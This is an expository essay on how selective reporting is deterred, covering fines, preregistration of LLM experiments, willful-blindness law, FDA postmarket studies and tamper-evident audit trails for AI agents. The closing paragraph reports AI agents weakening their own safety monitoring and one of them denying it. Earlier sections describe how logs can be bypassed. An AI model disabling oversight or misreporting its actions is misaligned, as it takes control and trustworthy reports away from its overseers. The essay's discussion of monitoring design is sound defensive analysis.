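If hiding the result is worth $30 million, the fine needed to deter it is $30 million when the agency catches half of all offenders, $270 million when it catches a tenth, and almost $3 billion when it catches one in a hundred. An American sponsor that waits for a formal notice and then posts its results risks very little.

Better detection usually allows a smaller fine to deter hiding bad results, but Dahm and colleagues found exceptions. Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of working, and its maker would earn $1 billion if doctors were certain it worked. Earnings rise with the cube of doctors' belief, as in one of the paper's examples. If the agency catches half of all useless drugs, a drug that passes its check has a 33% chance of working and earns $37 million, so a $37 million fine deters hiding. If the agency catches 80%, a drug that passes has a 56% chance of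 working and earns $171 million. Hiding a bad result now succeeds only one time in five, but the earnings are so much higher that the fine has to rise to about $43 million.

Another of their examples shows how a small increase in enforcement can reduce welfare. The agency must use one policy for two markets. When it catches 34% of bad products and the fine is 990, the firm in the first market reports honestly and the firm in the second hides its failures. Raising the detection rate to 36% and the fine to 1,000 would stop the second firm from hiding failures. But buyers in its market would then trust a product that had passed the agency's check, so the firm would stop testing. Total welfare would fall from 1,227 to 933.

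Detection may also depend on how serious the violation is. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, modeled a law that requires firms to disclose bad news but not good news, with a regulator who is more likely to catch the worst offenders. Suppose the battery manufacturer must publish any measurement below $40. Batteries without a published measurement sell for more than that, because many manufacturers have never measured theirs. The chance of catching a manufacturer who hides his measurement is almost zero if his battery is worth just under $40, and rises linearly to 100% if it is worthless. If he is caught, he loses the overpayment and pays a fine of the same size.

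Hiding results is profitable if the chance of detection is below one half. The maker of a $10 battery faces a 75% chance and complies, while the maker of a $30 battery faces a 25% chance and illegally stays silent. The dividing line is $20. Firms with the worst results obey the law, those with middling results break it, and those with the best results publish voluntarily.

If the fine is *k* times the overpayment, hiding is profitable when the chance of detection is below 1/(1 + *k*), so raising either the chance or the fine makes more firms comply. Franke and Simons find that raising the chance works better. If the regulator catches only 80% of manufacturers with worthless batteries, and proportionally fewer of the others, the dividing line falls to $15. Raising detection by a quarter moves it back to $20, but raising the fine by a quarter moves it only to about $18.

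Here too, stricter enforcement has the side effect of reducing the number of firms that disclose. It removes some of the worst batteries from the silent group, which raises the price of the batteries still in it, so fewer manufacturers with good batteries publish. Even so, prices are on average closer to the batteries' true values.

### When another attempt costs a dollar or two

Cheap computing almost eliminates the cost of investigations. If an AI system can analyze a dataset for $1.68, a cost measured in 2026, and each analysis of random data has an independent 5% chance of a significant result, getting one takes 20 analyses on average and costs about $34. Searching for a false positive is therefore profitable for anyone to whom it is worth more than that.

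Analyses of a single dataset are not independent, so some searches will take longer and some will never succeed. But Simmons and colleagues found an effect in 61% of their random datasets using only four common choices.

The problem is most severe when the AI system is also the subject of the experiment. Many researchers now give large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the tests that psychologists give to people. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares kinds of research by the cost of another attempt and the number of defensible choices the researcher has. Experiments on people offer many choices, but each new attempt is expensive. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but the test questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are cheap, and the researcher can also vary the model, the prompt wording, the settings and the rules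 for discarding answers.

Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one such experiment, testing models for anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could truthfully report that three models from different companies all showed the human bias, and readers would take the agreement as a check on the result, unaware that the researcher had picked the three from a much larger set.

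In the template she proposes, researchers register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for retrying or excluding answers. If they plan to check their result on several models, they list every model and report the result for each. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study, and attest that they have not started collecting data.

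Vaccaro quotes Horton and two co-authors, who objected in 2023 that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." She replies that low cost makes pre-registration more necessary, because it supplies the friction that cost no longer does. The condition for a complete registry supports the objection, at least for a dishonest researcher, because he can try different versions first, register the one that worked and run it again, all for a few dollars more.

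With the template, a researcher who wants to hide his earlier attempts has to state falsely that he made only a few, instead of just leaving them out. A false statement is easier to punish than an omission. Vaccaro accepts that the attestation cannot guarantee honesty but expects it to make dishonesty more damaging to a researcher's reputation.

### Committing before the data exist

A stronger remedy is to make secret attempts impossible. Researchers cannot search data that do not exist yet, so registration suits new experiments better than old datasets. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to researchers who use language models to label or judge their data.

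1. The researcher settles his prompts, settings and analysis on existing models.
2. He registers them, along with a rule that says which future models will count.
3. He waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. He runs the registered analysis on that model.

Anyone can check the date of the plan against the date of the model's release. The method also relies on the fact that prompts that produce a false result on one model often fail to do so on the next.

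Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers, using 11 ways of prompting and 20 models. For the first, models classified 100 peer reviews as human-written or AI-written. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. For the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Each day was about equally likely to be the lower one. The researchers counted a false result, or hack, if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

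| Test | Hacks on one model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Both, on the first model released after their own registration | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The last row comes from a plan they registered on March 25, 2026, six days before the model came out. It is the cleanest test, but seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

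The threshold for the diaries was also low. A model that chose days at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so the 27% of diary hacks that survived is roughly what luck alone would produce. Committing in advance seems to have removed the advantage of searching. Reducing the number that pass by luck would require a stricter threshold, such as the 59 out of 100 needed for an ordinary test at the 5% level.

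The protection held up fairly well against a more cunning hypothetical opponent. It still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the opponent registered the prompt that had worked best on the latest model or most often on earlier ones. It blocked at least half when the opponent used models from only one company, though some of those samples were small. Genuine effects were about as likely to replicate on the next model as on the same one. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

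Waiting for a better model would not help without the commitment, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack. The commitment fails if the researcher can register many plans privately and reveal only one. If each plan independently had a 27% chance of carrying over, five secret plans would give him a 79% chance of a false result. Some registries limit this by blocking near-duplicates or publishing every plan after a delay.

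### Sending every test through one platform

Detection is certain if senders can test only on a platform that records every test. Readers gain from this only if the platform publishes its records. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. The paper reports 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

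As with the best of several credit ratings, the highest of 27 scores will on average be too high. If the versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the excess is about 20 points. If the versions differ in quality, some of the lead will be real. A company that picked its best version using its own testers and entered only that one would get the real gain without the inflated score, because luck with the testers does not carry over to the voters.

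Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions per company at a time. They also found that the Arena had stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as removed. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking and ran private versions for the study. Their case against selective publication does not depend on this affiliation, since the Arena's operators already hold the full record and need only release it.

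### Planting false patterns

When nobody can stop or observe a search, a dataset's owner may still be able to make it less rewarding. Echenique and He propose that the owner release a copy with small random changes and keep the original to check researchers' claims. The changes create patterns that appear only in the copy. A researcher who searches everything is likely to report one of these patterns, while a researcher who starts with a good hypothesis will seldom encounter one.

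Suppose a dataset records five million gene variants for 20 people, some with a disease. An irrelevant variant has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the disease in all 20 people, so a searcher will find about five perfect but meaningless matches. Any of them would pass a check against the original data. Suppose instead that the owner flips 5% of the entries at random before releasing the data. A false match in the copy is also a match in the original only if none of its 20 entries was flipped, which has a probability of 0.95^20, or 36%. With 100 people, the probability would be 0.6%.

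The noise barely affects a researcher whose knowledge of biology has narrowed the cause to two variants. In the paper's basic model, one variant matches the disease perfectly in the original data and the other is its exact opposite, so 5% noise will almost never make him confuse them. Real hypotheses are harder to separate, so the data's owner has to weigh the harm to informed researchers against the number of searchers the noise exposes. Adding noise is practical for some large datasets, since the US Census Bureau already does it to protect people's privacy.

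The method targets researchers who search without a theory. It protects less against a researcher who has a favorite hypothesis and adjusts his analysis until the data support it. It is also weaker when researchers can keep submitting claims. With 20 people in the dataset, a researcher who submits three false matches has a 74% chance that at least one will pass, so the owner also has to record and limit submissions.

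## Duties to investigate and the doctrine of willful blindness

Registries, analysis plans and disclosure laws deal with investigations that somebody carried out. A sender who never investigates has nothing to register or reveal, and Polinsky and Shavell showed that a duty to reveal results can discourage senders from investigating.

Since 1976 the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required manufacturers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk, but it did not generally require them to test their chemicals. The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was hard to do without test data. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests of fewer than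 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began reviewing chemicals in 1979. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

Lawmakers and courts can close such a gap by requiring someone to investigate or by treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge.

### Laws that require someone to look

| Duty | Who must look | Who decides how | What can happen to those who don't |
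|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of children's products | The manufacturer or importer, using an approved laboratory | The Consumer Product Safety Commission | They may not sell the product |
| Studies of drugs already on sale | The drug company | The company writes a protocol and the FDA reviews it | Fines or action against the drug |
| Due diligence under Section 11 of the Securities Act | Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell new securities) and others | They do, and a court judges their work afterward | They pay investors' losses |
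| Internal-control reviews under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Managers, and outside auditors at larger companies | Managers and auditors, within regulators' standards | The SEC can penalize the company |
| Oversight under Delaware corporate law | Directors | Directors | Shareholders can sue them, though they seldom win |

Under Section 11, a company that sells securities with a misleading registration statement is liable to investors even if it made an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriters can escape liability for most of the document only if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a builder of bowling alleys had sold bonds shortly before it went bankrupt. The underwriters could not use this defense because their lawyers had accepted managers' answers without checking them against the company's contracts and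 minutes. The defense also failed for a director who had joined the board only weeks before the sale.

The duty is weaker for audited accounts and other sections that an expert has certified, where underwriters need only to have had no reasonable ground for doubt. This gives them little reason to look for problems the auditor missed, although a court can hold them liable if they ignored warning signs.

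Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires managers to review every year whether their company's controls would catch serious accounting errors, and to publish any material weakness. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) found that auditors detected about three-quarters of the control problems that companies had not already fixed, and that companies tended to rate the problems as less severe than the auditors did.

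Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had admitted the weakness at the time. Because the sample includes only companies whose controls had failed, it cannot show how often compulsory reviews work, but it does show that they can miss or play down weaknesses.

The directors' duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors for referrals. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance. They are liable if they make no effort to do so, or if they have a system and consciously ignore it. A poor system alone does not make them liable, and the judge called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

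Some shareholder suits have got past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries had to recall all its products in 2015 after contaminated ice cream killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed in 2019. The board's alleged failure was that it had organized its work so that it never received the test results, not that it had hidden them.

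### How often companies finish the studies the FDA orders

The 2007 law that required companies to report trial results also let the FDA order studies of serious risks after approving a drug. Before then, it could only ask companies for a written commitment to study such risks. Studies after approval are important because, as Kaplan found, the most common number of studies behind a new approval fell to one in 2017. Mezher (2019), in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication*, reported that companies rarely ran further trials of a drug for its first approved use without an FDA requirement or a written commitment.

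The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, released in April 2026, covers studies that were still open in September 2024.

| Purpose of the study | Open studies | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a serious safety risk | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Testing the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Confirming the benefit of a drug with accelerated approval, which rests on early or indirect evidence | 113 | 19 (17%) |
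| Confirming the benefit of a drug approved on animal data | 18 | 0 |
| All | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |

Lists of open studies can exaggerate delays because finished studies drop off them, so it is better to follow all the studies ordered in one year. The FDA ordered 316 in fiscal year 2018. Six years later, companies had completed 112 (35%) to the agency's satisfaction, and the agency had released them from 64 (20%), for example because a study was no longer feasible. Another 75 (24%) were behind schedule, and the rest were on schedule but not yet closed.

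RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported a more favorable figure in July 2026. Researchers followed 88 trials of 59 drugs and found that companies had completed 86% of the trials and published 88% of the completed ones, so about three in four of the 88 trials had a published result.

The two sets of figures measure different things. The 88 trials all came from requirements or commitments made when the FDA approved the drug. The agency's count also includes laboratory studies and orders issued later, and it grows by about 300 a year. The 88 trials also include voluntary commitments, which companies are more likely to fulfill. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 69% of the commitments they made in fiscal 2018. A trial can also count as completed even if it finished years late.

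Delays matter because patients take the drug in the meantime. Hilzenrath describes Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were limited. The agency ordered a study of 300 patients to investigate side effects, including liver damage, but by the fall of 2025 the manufacturer had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA has identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused, and in 2026 it proposed withdrawing its approval.

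The record for devices is no better. According to *How Much Do Physicians Really Know About FDA Drug and Device Regulation* (2024), companies had completed and publicly reported one-third of the required studies of the highest-risk devices after eight to ten years. In mid-2026, 12 of the 21 active orders in the FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* were behind schedule. Two of the late orders, from 2019 and 2020, require makers of duodenoscopes, tubes used to examine the upper intestine, to check the devices for bacteria. Elsewhere, the FDA still lists as delayed a study of an ankle implant it approved in 2009.

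The FDA attributes some delays to difficulty in recruiting patients, which is plausible because patients can already get the drug without joining a trial. But companies also have little reason to hurry. The fine for a late safety study can start at $250,000 and reach $10 million, before adjustment for inflation, and the FDA excuses delays with good cause. Researchers quoted by ConsultantLive found that companies face few consequences for late confirmatory trials. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA withhold accelerated approval until such a trial is under way.

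The power to order studies has not clearly led to faster warnings. In an analysis of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, reported by AJMC, the time from approval to the first safety action did not change significantly after the 2007 law. Other things, including the use of faster approval routes, also changed over those years, so the comparison cannot rule out a benefit.

### Treating avoidance as knowledge

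Many laws punish only people who act knowingly, which gives a wrongdoer a reason to stay ignorant. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Spurr v. United States* (1899), which a later opinion cites as an early version of willful blindness. A bank president had certified checks for a customer who did not have the money to cover them. The Court said that a jury could presume wrongful intent if a bank officer purposely kept himself ignorant of the customer's balance.

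The modern doctrine developed largely in drug-courier cases. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said he did not know the marijuana was there, but there was evidence that he had noticed the compartment and chosen not to investigate. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge.

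*Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) brought the doctrine into patent law. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything but its cosmetic features and supplied the copies to an American retailer. Before selling them, it asked a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied the SEB fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. His letter was honest, but Pentalpha had withheld the fact most likely to lead him to the patent.

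Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. The Supreme Court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge and, as Rantanen (2011) explains, set two requirements:

1. The defendant must actually believe that the fact is very likely true.
2. The defendant must also have taken deliberate steps to keep from finding out.

The Court rejected a lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. According to the National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement*, the Court objected that this test required only a known risk, not an active effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost, mainly because the Court could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, thought willful blindness was not the same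 as knowledge (Day Pitney).

The False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly overcharge the federal government, is stricter than the doctrine of willful blindness. Since 1986 its definition of "knowingly" has included both deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether a claim is true. Congress wanted the Act to cover contractors who avoid learning the truth and fail to make simple inquiries.

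### A company that never orders the study

Suppose a drug company's scientists think a drug probably damages the liver, and its executives decide not to run a study. If the scientists put the risk in writing and the executives believed them, the first part of the *Global-Tech* test may be met. The second part is harder to prove, because the executives declined to create a source of information rather than blocking an existing one, and could say the money was better spent elsewhere.

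In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a man who had rented a house to gamblers was accused of helping them run an illegal business there. He could have driven past the house to see what was going on, but he did not. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on deliberate ignorance, because the landlord had shown no curiosity but had done nothing to avoid learning the truth.

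The company would face more legal risk if it canceled a planned study after seeing worrying early data, told its scientists to stop writing reports, or, like Pentalpha, gave an outside expert an incomplete file. It would have to explain each of these acts. A company that expects a study to give an unwelcome answer can avoid this risk by deciding against the study before anyone writes a protocol.

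A court can treat a willfully blind company as knowing about the danger and hold it liable under a law that punishes knowing conduct. But the company still has no study to publish, so doctors do not learn from the ruling how often the drug damages the liver.

In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal judge found that tobacco companies had long had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to conduct biological research on smoking in their own laboratories, and had used lawyers to steer and shield research. The court held the companies liable for fraud because of what they had told the public, not because they had failed to run studies.

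A sender who makes a claim is easier to hold liable than one who stays silent. A battery manufacturer who certifies to the army that his batteries meet a standard, without having tested any, risks liability under the False Claims Act for reckless disregard of the truth. If he makes no claim, liability for not testing generally requires a separate duty to test.

Medicare, the federal health program for older people, has used both of these approaches. Doctors and hospitals must return overpayments within 60 days of identifying them. From 2016, an overpayment counted as identified if they should have found it through reasonable diligence, which in effect gave them a duty to look. Since 2025, it has counted only if they knew about it, deliberately avoided knowing, or recklessly disregarded the truth. A clinic that never reviews its billing now faces less risk of liability, unless it has reason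 to suspect a problem.

### Who chooses the test

A duty to investigate works best if the regulator knows which tests are worth running. Suppose each of 100 manufacturers sells a product with a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would cause $1 million of harm. A test would reveal the defect in time to prevent the harm, so it is worth $100,000 on average. The test costs $40,000 for 70 of the manufacturers and $240,000 for the other 30, whose products are harder to test.

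A regulator who knows which 70 manufacturers can test cheaply would order only those tests, for a net gain of $4.2 million. Without that information, the regulator has to order all the tests or none. All 100 tests would cost $10 million, which is what they are worth, so the mandate would produce no net gain. Strict liability would lead the right 70 manufacturers to test without an order, if companies actually paid for all the harm.

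If a regulator can order a test but not control its design, the company can choose a test that is unlikely to find anything. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug causes a liver injury in one patient out of 200, and patients who don't take it never get the injury.

| Patients in the study | Chance that a study of a harmful drug finds no injuries | Chance that the drug is harmful after a study with no injuries |
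|---|---|---|
| 21 | 90% | 47% |
| 300 | 22% | 18% |
| 600 | 5% | 5% |

All three companies could truthfully report that they had run the required study and found no injuries. A doctor who looked only at the conclusion would be equally reassured by each, although the smallest study barely changes the odds.

A small sample is the easiest weakness to spot, but a company can also follow patients for too short a time, recruit unusually healthy ones or measure an outcome that seldom changes. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes (2005) reviewed 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. More than 90% of the government-funded studies found an effect, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat that responds poorly to estrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. Scientists still disagree about the danger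 to people, but a test on an insensitive animal cannot settle the question.

*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* notes that studies completed after a drug's approval often do not improve on the existing evidence of its benefit. The FDA can refuse to accept an inadequate study. In fiscal 2024, it closed 19 unmet orders and replaced them with revised ones.

Regulators can also change who hires the tester. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Misreporting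 readings is worse than choosing a weak test, but the incentive to please the client is the same.

### Whether secrecy encourages companies to look

Companies often say they would investigate themselves more if the results could not be used against them. Some American states have responded with self-audit privileges, which keep a company's internal review of its legal compliance out of court. Oregon passed the first such law for environmental audits in 1993, and more than 20 states followed with privileges, reduced penalties or both.

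Suppose a factory has a 30% chance of an undetected leak that would waste $60,000 of chemicals. A $2,000 audit would find any leak, and repairing it would cost $40,000. Any leak would also have harmed the neighbors, and an audit report documenting it would raise their chance of winning $200,000 in court by 50 percentage points.

- If it does not audit, the factory loses $18,000 on average.
- If it audits and neighbors can use the report, it loses $44,000 on average.
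- If it audits and the report is privileged, it loses $14,000 on average.

With the privilege, the factory runs the audit and stops the leak, but the neighbors lose evidence of past harm. If the leak wasted only $20,000 of chemicals, the factory would lose $6,000 on average without an audit and would not run one even with the privilege.

Opponents reply that companies already have good reasons to audit, so a privilege mostly hides what they would have found anyway. A federal appeals court took this view in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), when it refused to protect routine safety reviews. The EPA has also opposed privileges, and its policy instead waives most of the penalty for companies that find a violation through an audit, report it within 21 days and fix it.

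The evidence favors leniency over secrecy. A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that state audit laws had increased auditing. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if they had immunity from prosecution, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. The study counted reports rather than audits, so it cannot show how many more companies looked for violations.

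In 1996 Congress created a narrower privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination, for instance by sending people of different races to pose as loan applicants. The lender can keep the results private only if it corrects any likely violations. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily reveals part of the results or uses them in its defense, so it cannot reveal the favorable part of a test and keep the rest private. The privilege also does not cover whether the lender ran a test, when, or by what method. A lender could still publish one good test and keep three bad ones private, but an opponent in court could find out that it had run four.

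## How an audit trail records an investigation

A court can ask a lender how many tests it ran, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the lender's records. A researcher's list of analyses at the end of a paper depends on his own records in the same way. An audit trail relies instead on entries that a computer writes while the researcher works.

Researchers write registrations and analysis plans before the work, so they have to predict what they will want to do. A log contains only the analyses they ran, so they can follow up a surprise or change their minds about an outcome without breaking a commitment.

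An audit trail does not stop a researcher from searching through analyses for a favorable result. But a reader who can see that he ran 20 analyses knows not to treat the one he reports as if it had a 5% false-positive rate.

### Chaining the entries

Each entry in an audit trail records what the researcher did, the data and code used, the result, and the time. The log uses append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Someone who controls the computer can often get around that restriction, so designers add a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The computer calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

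Suppose a researcher runs five analyses of whether a training course raises wages. He wants to publish the fifth, but the third found that the course significantly lowers wages. To keep the arithmetic short, let the fingerprint have only three digits. The chain starts from a fixed value of 500. For each analysis, the computer multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the p-value in hundredths, and keeps the last three digits.

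| Analysis | p-value | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint | New fingerprint without analysis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 500 | 562 | 562 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 562 | 965 | 965 |
| 3 | 0.02 (lowers wages) | 965 | 757 | |
| 4 | 0.44 | 757 | 343 | 799 |
| 5 | 0.03 (raises wages) | 343 | 404 | 596 |

If he deletes only the third entry, the fourth still gives 757 as the previous fingerprint, but the entry now before it ends in 965. Anyone who repeats the arithmetic will find the mismatch. To hide it, he has to recalculate every later fingerprint, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The rewritten log is consistent, but it ends in 596 instead of 404.

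The last step is therefore to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider. If the researcher sent 404 to a journal on the day he finished, the journal can later tell that a log ending in 596 is not the original, without seeing any of the analyses. The deposit also proves that the log existed by that date, whereas a researcher could write false times into a log on his own computer.

Many real logs use a hash function called SHA-256, which covers the whole entry and has about 10^77 possible values. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

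In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of this kind for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running code, searching databases and using other software. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry depended on it. It exposed none of the ten attempts to present a rewritten history, but comparing the log with fingerprints stored externally exposed all ten.

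### Analyses that never enter the log

The researcher could copy the wage data to his own laptop, try 20 analyses there, and repeat only the successful one in the logged system. The log would then have one entry with a correct fingerprint, and it would match the outsider's copy. A reader who trusts the log would assume a false-positive rate of 5%, although the true rate could be as high as 64%.

This log has integrity, because nobody can alter an entry unnoticed, but it lacks completeness. Cryptography can provide integrity but not completeness. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals, and the recorder does not log actions that bypass it.

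A log can be complete only if researchers have to go through it to get something they need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies complete mediation, an old computer security principle under which a system checks every attempted access at the point of use instead of granting broad permission at the start. Such a system can also record every request.

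| Where the log sits | What the researcher cannot do without leaving an entry | What he can still do unseen |
|---|---|---|
| With the data, on a server that returns results but never releases the data | Analyze that dataset | Analyze another dataset that bears on the question |
| With the tools, at a gateway that handles every request from an AI agent | Have the agent run code or query a database | Use an agent or computer outside the gateway |
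| With the computing power, at the company that rents out the machines | Run a very large job, such as training an AI model | Run a regression on a laptop |

For ordinary statistics, the best place to keep an audit log is where the data are held. Researchers who use confidential US Census records already have to work on computers in secure centers and get their results cleared before taking them out. A log kept there could cover every analysis of those records. It could not do so for a dataset that anyone can already download.

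A gateway also has to keep running the right software. Some processors can sign a statement of which code they are running, so an outsider could check that nobody had replaced the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this check to future work and note that a stolen signing key would defeat it.

### Brokers' records

From 1997, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 required American securities brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, according to the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*. The agency amended the rule in 2022 to let brokers use an audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and must allow the broker to re-create the original record.

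eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* currently requires brokers to keep daily trading records for six years and business messages for three. Their recordkeeping system must also automatically verify "the completeness and accuracy" of its storage process. This checks that the system stores all of each record it receives, but not that it receives every record.

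The rule does not cover most drafts. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail applies to final records, such as the list of a day's trades, but not to each update during the day. The proposed rule included a phrase that would have covered interim versions, but the agency deleted it. If a similar rule governed the wage study, the researcher could keep the fifth analysis as his final record and discard the other four as drafts.

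Regulators seldom look at the locked copies. Brokers usually answer requests from their everyday systems, which are easier to search, and SEC staff typically ask for the locked copies only if they suspect someone has altered a record.

The largest audit trail failures have involved missing records rather than altered ones. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose employees had routinely discussed business in text messages on their personal phones. The firms had not archived these messages.

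### Records of drug trials and drug tests

The FDA has had rules for electronic records since 1997. Its current advice for clinical trials, *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024), says that an audit trail must record who changed a piece of data, when, and the old and new values. It should also give the reason for the change, and nobody should be able to switch it off. The trail need not capture every keystroke, but if the software prompts someone to correct an answer, the trail should keep the original answer.

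Sponsors should also record who opened files that reveal which patients received the drug. This record could help readers of registries judge whether researchers had seen the results before they changed an outcome or registered the trial.

The FDA's audit-trail requirements have several gaps. The agency does not check whether hospitals' own record systems comply, so its scrutiny starts when the data enter the sponsor's system. The trail records changes to the data, so a statistician who tries ten analyses on the finished dataset may leave no trace in it. Since 2003 the agency has also chosen not to enforce some of the requirements, although it still expects sponsors to protect their records in some way.

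FDA inspectors have found selective testing in drug factories. In January 2014 the agency barred Ranbaxy's plant in Toansa, India, from supplying drug ingredients to the American market. Inspectors had found that when materials failed a test, staff retested them until they got an acceptable result, like the battery manufacturer who stops at his first success, and did not report the failures.

### Recorders for AI agents

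AI agents may be easier to log than people because they act through software. Each entry in the Agent Flight Recorder has eight parts, including the action the agent proposed, any automatic safety check or human approval, the command that ran, and its result. The recorder therefore preserves a failed analysis as fully as a successful one. It deliberately omits the agent's written reasoning, partly because AI model providers may forbid customers to log it. An analysis that the agent considered but never ran would not appear.

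Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost on simulated work.

| | Ordinary log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to write an entry | 20 millionths of a second | 48 millionths of a second |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

About one entry in a hundred took much longer, roughly 0.03 seconds, because the recorder also prepared a fingerprint to send outside. At these rates, logging an agent that ran all 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment would take about a second and 1.2 megabytes. A log that kept the full text of every answer would be larger.

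*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a broader log that follows a language model from its training data to its use by customers. Software writes entries when someone trains, tests or releases a version, and managers add entries when they approve a release or waive a rule. In one hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the log to look up which version was running that day, what instructions it had, and who had approved it.

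Such a log would also show how many versions a company tested before choosing one to publicize, such as the 27 that Meta tried privately on Chatbot Arena. But Ojewale and colleagues note that checking the chain proves only that the history is "complete relative to the stored log". They built a small working version and describe the extra effort as modest, but they did not measure it. They also note that a log records the order of events but not their causes.

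### Who should keep the log

A person who holds the only copy of a log can rewrite the whole chain, lose it, or stop recording. An AI agent might alter a log it can reach, and the company that runs the agent might alter one on its own servers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

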